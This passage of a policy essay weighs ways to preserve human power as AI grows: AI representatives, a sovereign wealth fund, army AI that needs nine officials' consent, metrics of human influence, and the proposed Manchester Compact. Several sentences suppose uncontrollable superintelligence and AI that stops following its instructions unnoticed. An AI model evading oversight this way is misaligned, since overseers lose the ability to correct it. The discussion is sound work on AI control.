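As a first step, Fujimoto and Benz recommend research into monitoring the computing power used for military AI. They also discuss "confidence-building measures", in which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to limit it. Some critics of arms control reply that openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy.

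### Personal AI representatives

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that would argue for their interests and keep up with competition better than people can. Aguirre wants such assistants to have a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, to put their users' interests above those of the company providing them. Public bodies, nonprofits or certified companies would make them available to everyone.

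Suppose 10,000 tenants of one landlord each have an AI representative. Overnight, the representatives compare leases, find the same illegal charge in every one and organise a rent strike. The landlord gives in because he needs the rent. If the government paid him directly on the tenants' behalf, the same representatives could sue him but would have no rent to withhold. Good representation helps people use leverage they already have, and can combine amounts that would be useless separately, but it does not make anyone need the people it represents.

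A country could introduce these assistants without waiting for other countries, and they might be most valuable early on, while workers and taxpayers still have a lot of bargaining power.

Developers could share control more directly by publishing their models for anyone to run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Coda Story that this works well for modest AI, but that people can easily remove a published model's safeguards, and stronger models could help them build weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre doubts that open models would spread power much, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

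### Why income does not restore leverage

Broad ownership of AI companies is meant to replace wages. Aguirre suggests that governments tax AI companies and put some of the money into a fund that holds their stock and pays dividends to the public. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a version of this, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year would pay a 50% tax in stock.

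A worker whose pay stops can stop working, but someone whose dividend stops has nothing to withhold.

Shares can carry votes as well as dividends, and the votes matter more for power. A fund with half the votes in an AI company could replace its directors. But if the president chose the fund's managers, the votes would add to the president's power. Citizens would gain collective power only if they elected the managers or voted the shares themselves, and only if the directors they chose could change what the AI did.

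Large dividends would also give people a reason to oppose limits on AI. Paying $1,000 a month to 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would need about $100 trillion of stock to cover that, roughly the world's annual output. AI companies would have to become enormous, and voters would lose income whenever the government restrained those companies. Sanders's two bills therefore conflict, because one would pause the growth that the other would need.

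A national fund would do nothing for people in countries without large AI companies. Bostrom told Coda Story that everyone should share in the gains from superintelligence because everyone would be exposed to its risks, even a farmer who had nothing to do with AI.

### AI bound to law

Automation could remove the soldiers and officials who might refuse a leader's illegal orders. Fisher argues that better laws alone would not make up for losing them, because a government with superintelligent AI would be too strong to control unless oversight and enforcement also improved. He wants legislatures and courts to have their own AI to check the executive's, with people still in charge. He would plan as if voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

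The army's AI could provide such a check by requiring several people's consent. For example, it might refuse to act inside the country unless five of nine officials approve, some from the courts and some from the opposition. If each official has a 20% chance of going along with a coup, and they decide independently, the chance that at least five do is about 2%. If the AI instead obeyed one president with a 20% chance of attempting a coup, the risk would be ten times as high.

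This would recreate some of the leverage that soldiers now have, though only for nine people. The public would benefit as long as it could influence who those nine were. A president who appointed all nine would defeat the purpose, as would an engineer who could quietly change the software. The rule would also need an exception for foreign attacks, and a ruler might invoke it by calling a protest a foreign attack.

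### Tracking human influence

Governments publish figures on wages and employment but not on how many decisions people still make. Kulveit and colleagues want them to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also want governments to track how much popular writing and video comes from AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. AI's role in lobbying deserves particular attention because lobbying turns money into political influence.

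These measures would count a company as run by humans even if its directors signed every decision without reading it, so statisticians would have to combine the figures with a test like the planted mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical.

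A warning is also useless if nobody can act on it. Parliament could decide on its response in advance, for example by requiring a referendum on limiting AI once taxes on AI companies reach a quarter of the government's revenue. Waiting until then to choose a response would be risky, because the companies would have more influence over the choice.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control of AI. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, and he wants the group to agree to a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

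- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A government too dependent on its AI to turn it off might still formally meet these terms. The compact would better preserve practical power if it also required governments to remain able to run essential services without AI.

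Developers may also be unable to keep the promise of control. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Agreement will be difficult. In September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The guardrails do not explicitly call for such a body, which leaves room for a deal, but independent checks achieve little if nobody has the authority to act on them. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies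 and a tight timetable as further obstacles.

### Slower cures, China and worse decisions

Limits on AI could lead to deaths by delaying cures. Aguirre concedes the delay and calls it "a real cost", but he replies that people can always build more powerful AI later, once it is safe, and that almost everyone will still benefit, though people who die in the meantime will not. Suppose a five-year delay leads to 10 million deaths a year, or 50 million in all. That equals the expected deaths from a 0.6% chance of human extinction, given that about 8 billion people are alive. A delay that reduced the risk of extinction by a full percentage point would therefore be expected to save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. The delay would be much harder to justify if the only danger were that people lost power but still lived comfortably, because those deaths would then preserve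 self-government rather than prevent more deaths.

Rivalry with China is a reason to doubt any limit that one country adopts alone. Fisher warns that the United States will "cede the race to China" if it only regulates and slows down AI. Aguirre answers that the race only determines "which nation superintelligence gets first", because nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. He is right if alignment fails, but governments that expect it to succeed have a strong reason to race, since the winner would get an obedient AI and the loser may have to obey the winner.

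A treaty would address both fears, and China's rulers also have reason to want one, since an AI they couldn't control would threaten the Communist Party's power. Fisher wants the United States to modernise its army while improving its checks on power and looking for chances to de-escalate.

Reserving roles for people can also force the public to accept worse decisions. The research on statistical formulas suggests that a law letting doctors overrule a better AI might kill patients. Countries could avoid most of this harm by reserving only the decisions that let people change other decisions, such as who commands the armed forces, what the law is, what goals public AI systems pursue and whether to keep using them. AI could then make every diagnosis in a hospital while parliament decided how much to spend on the dying and on the young. Parliament would still need some people who understood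 hospitals well enough to notice if the AI stopped following its instructions.
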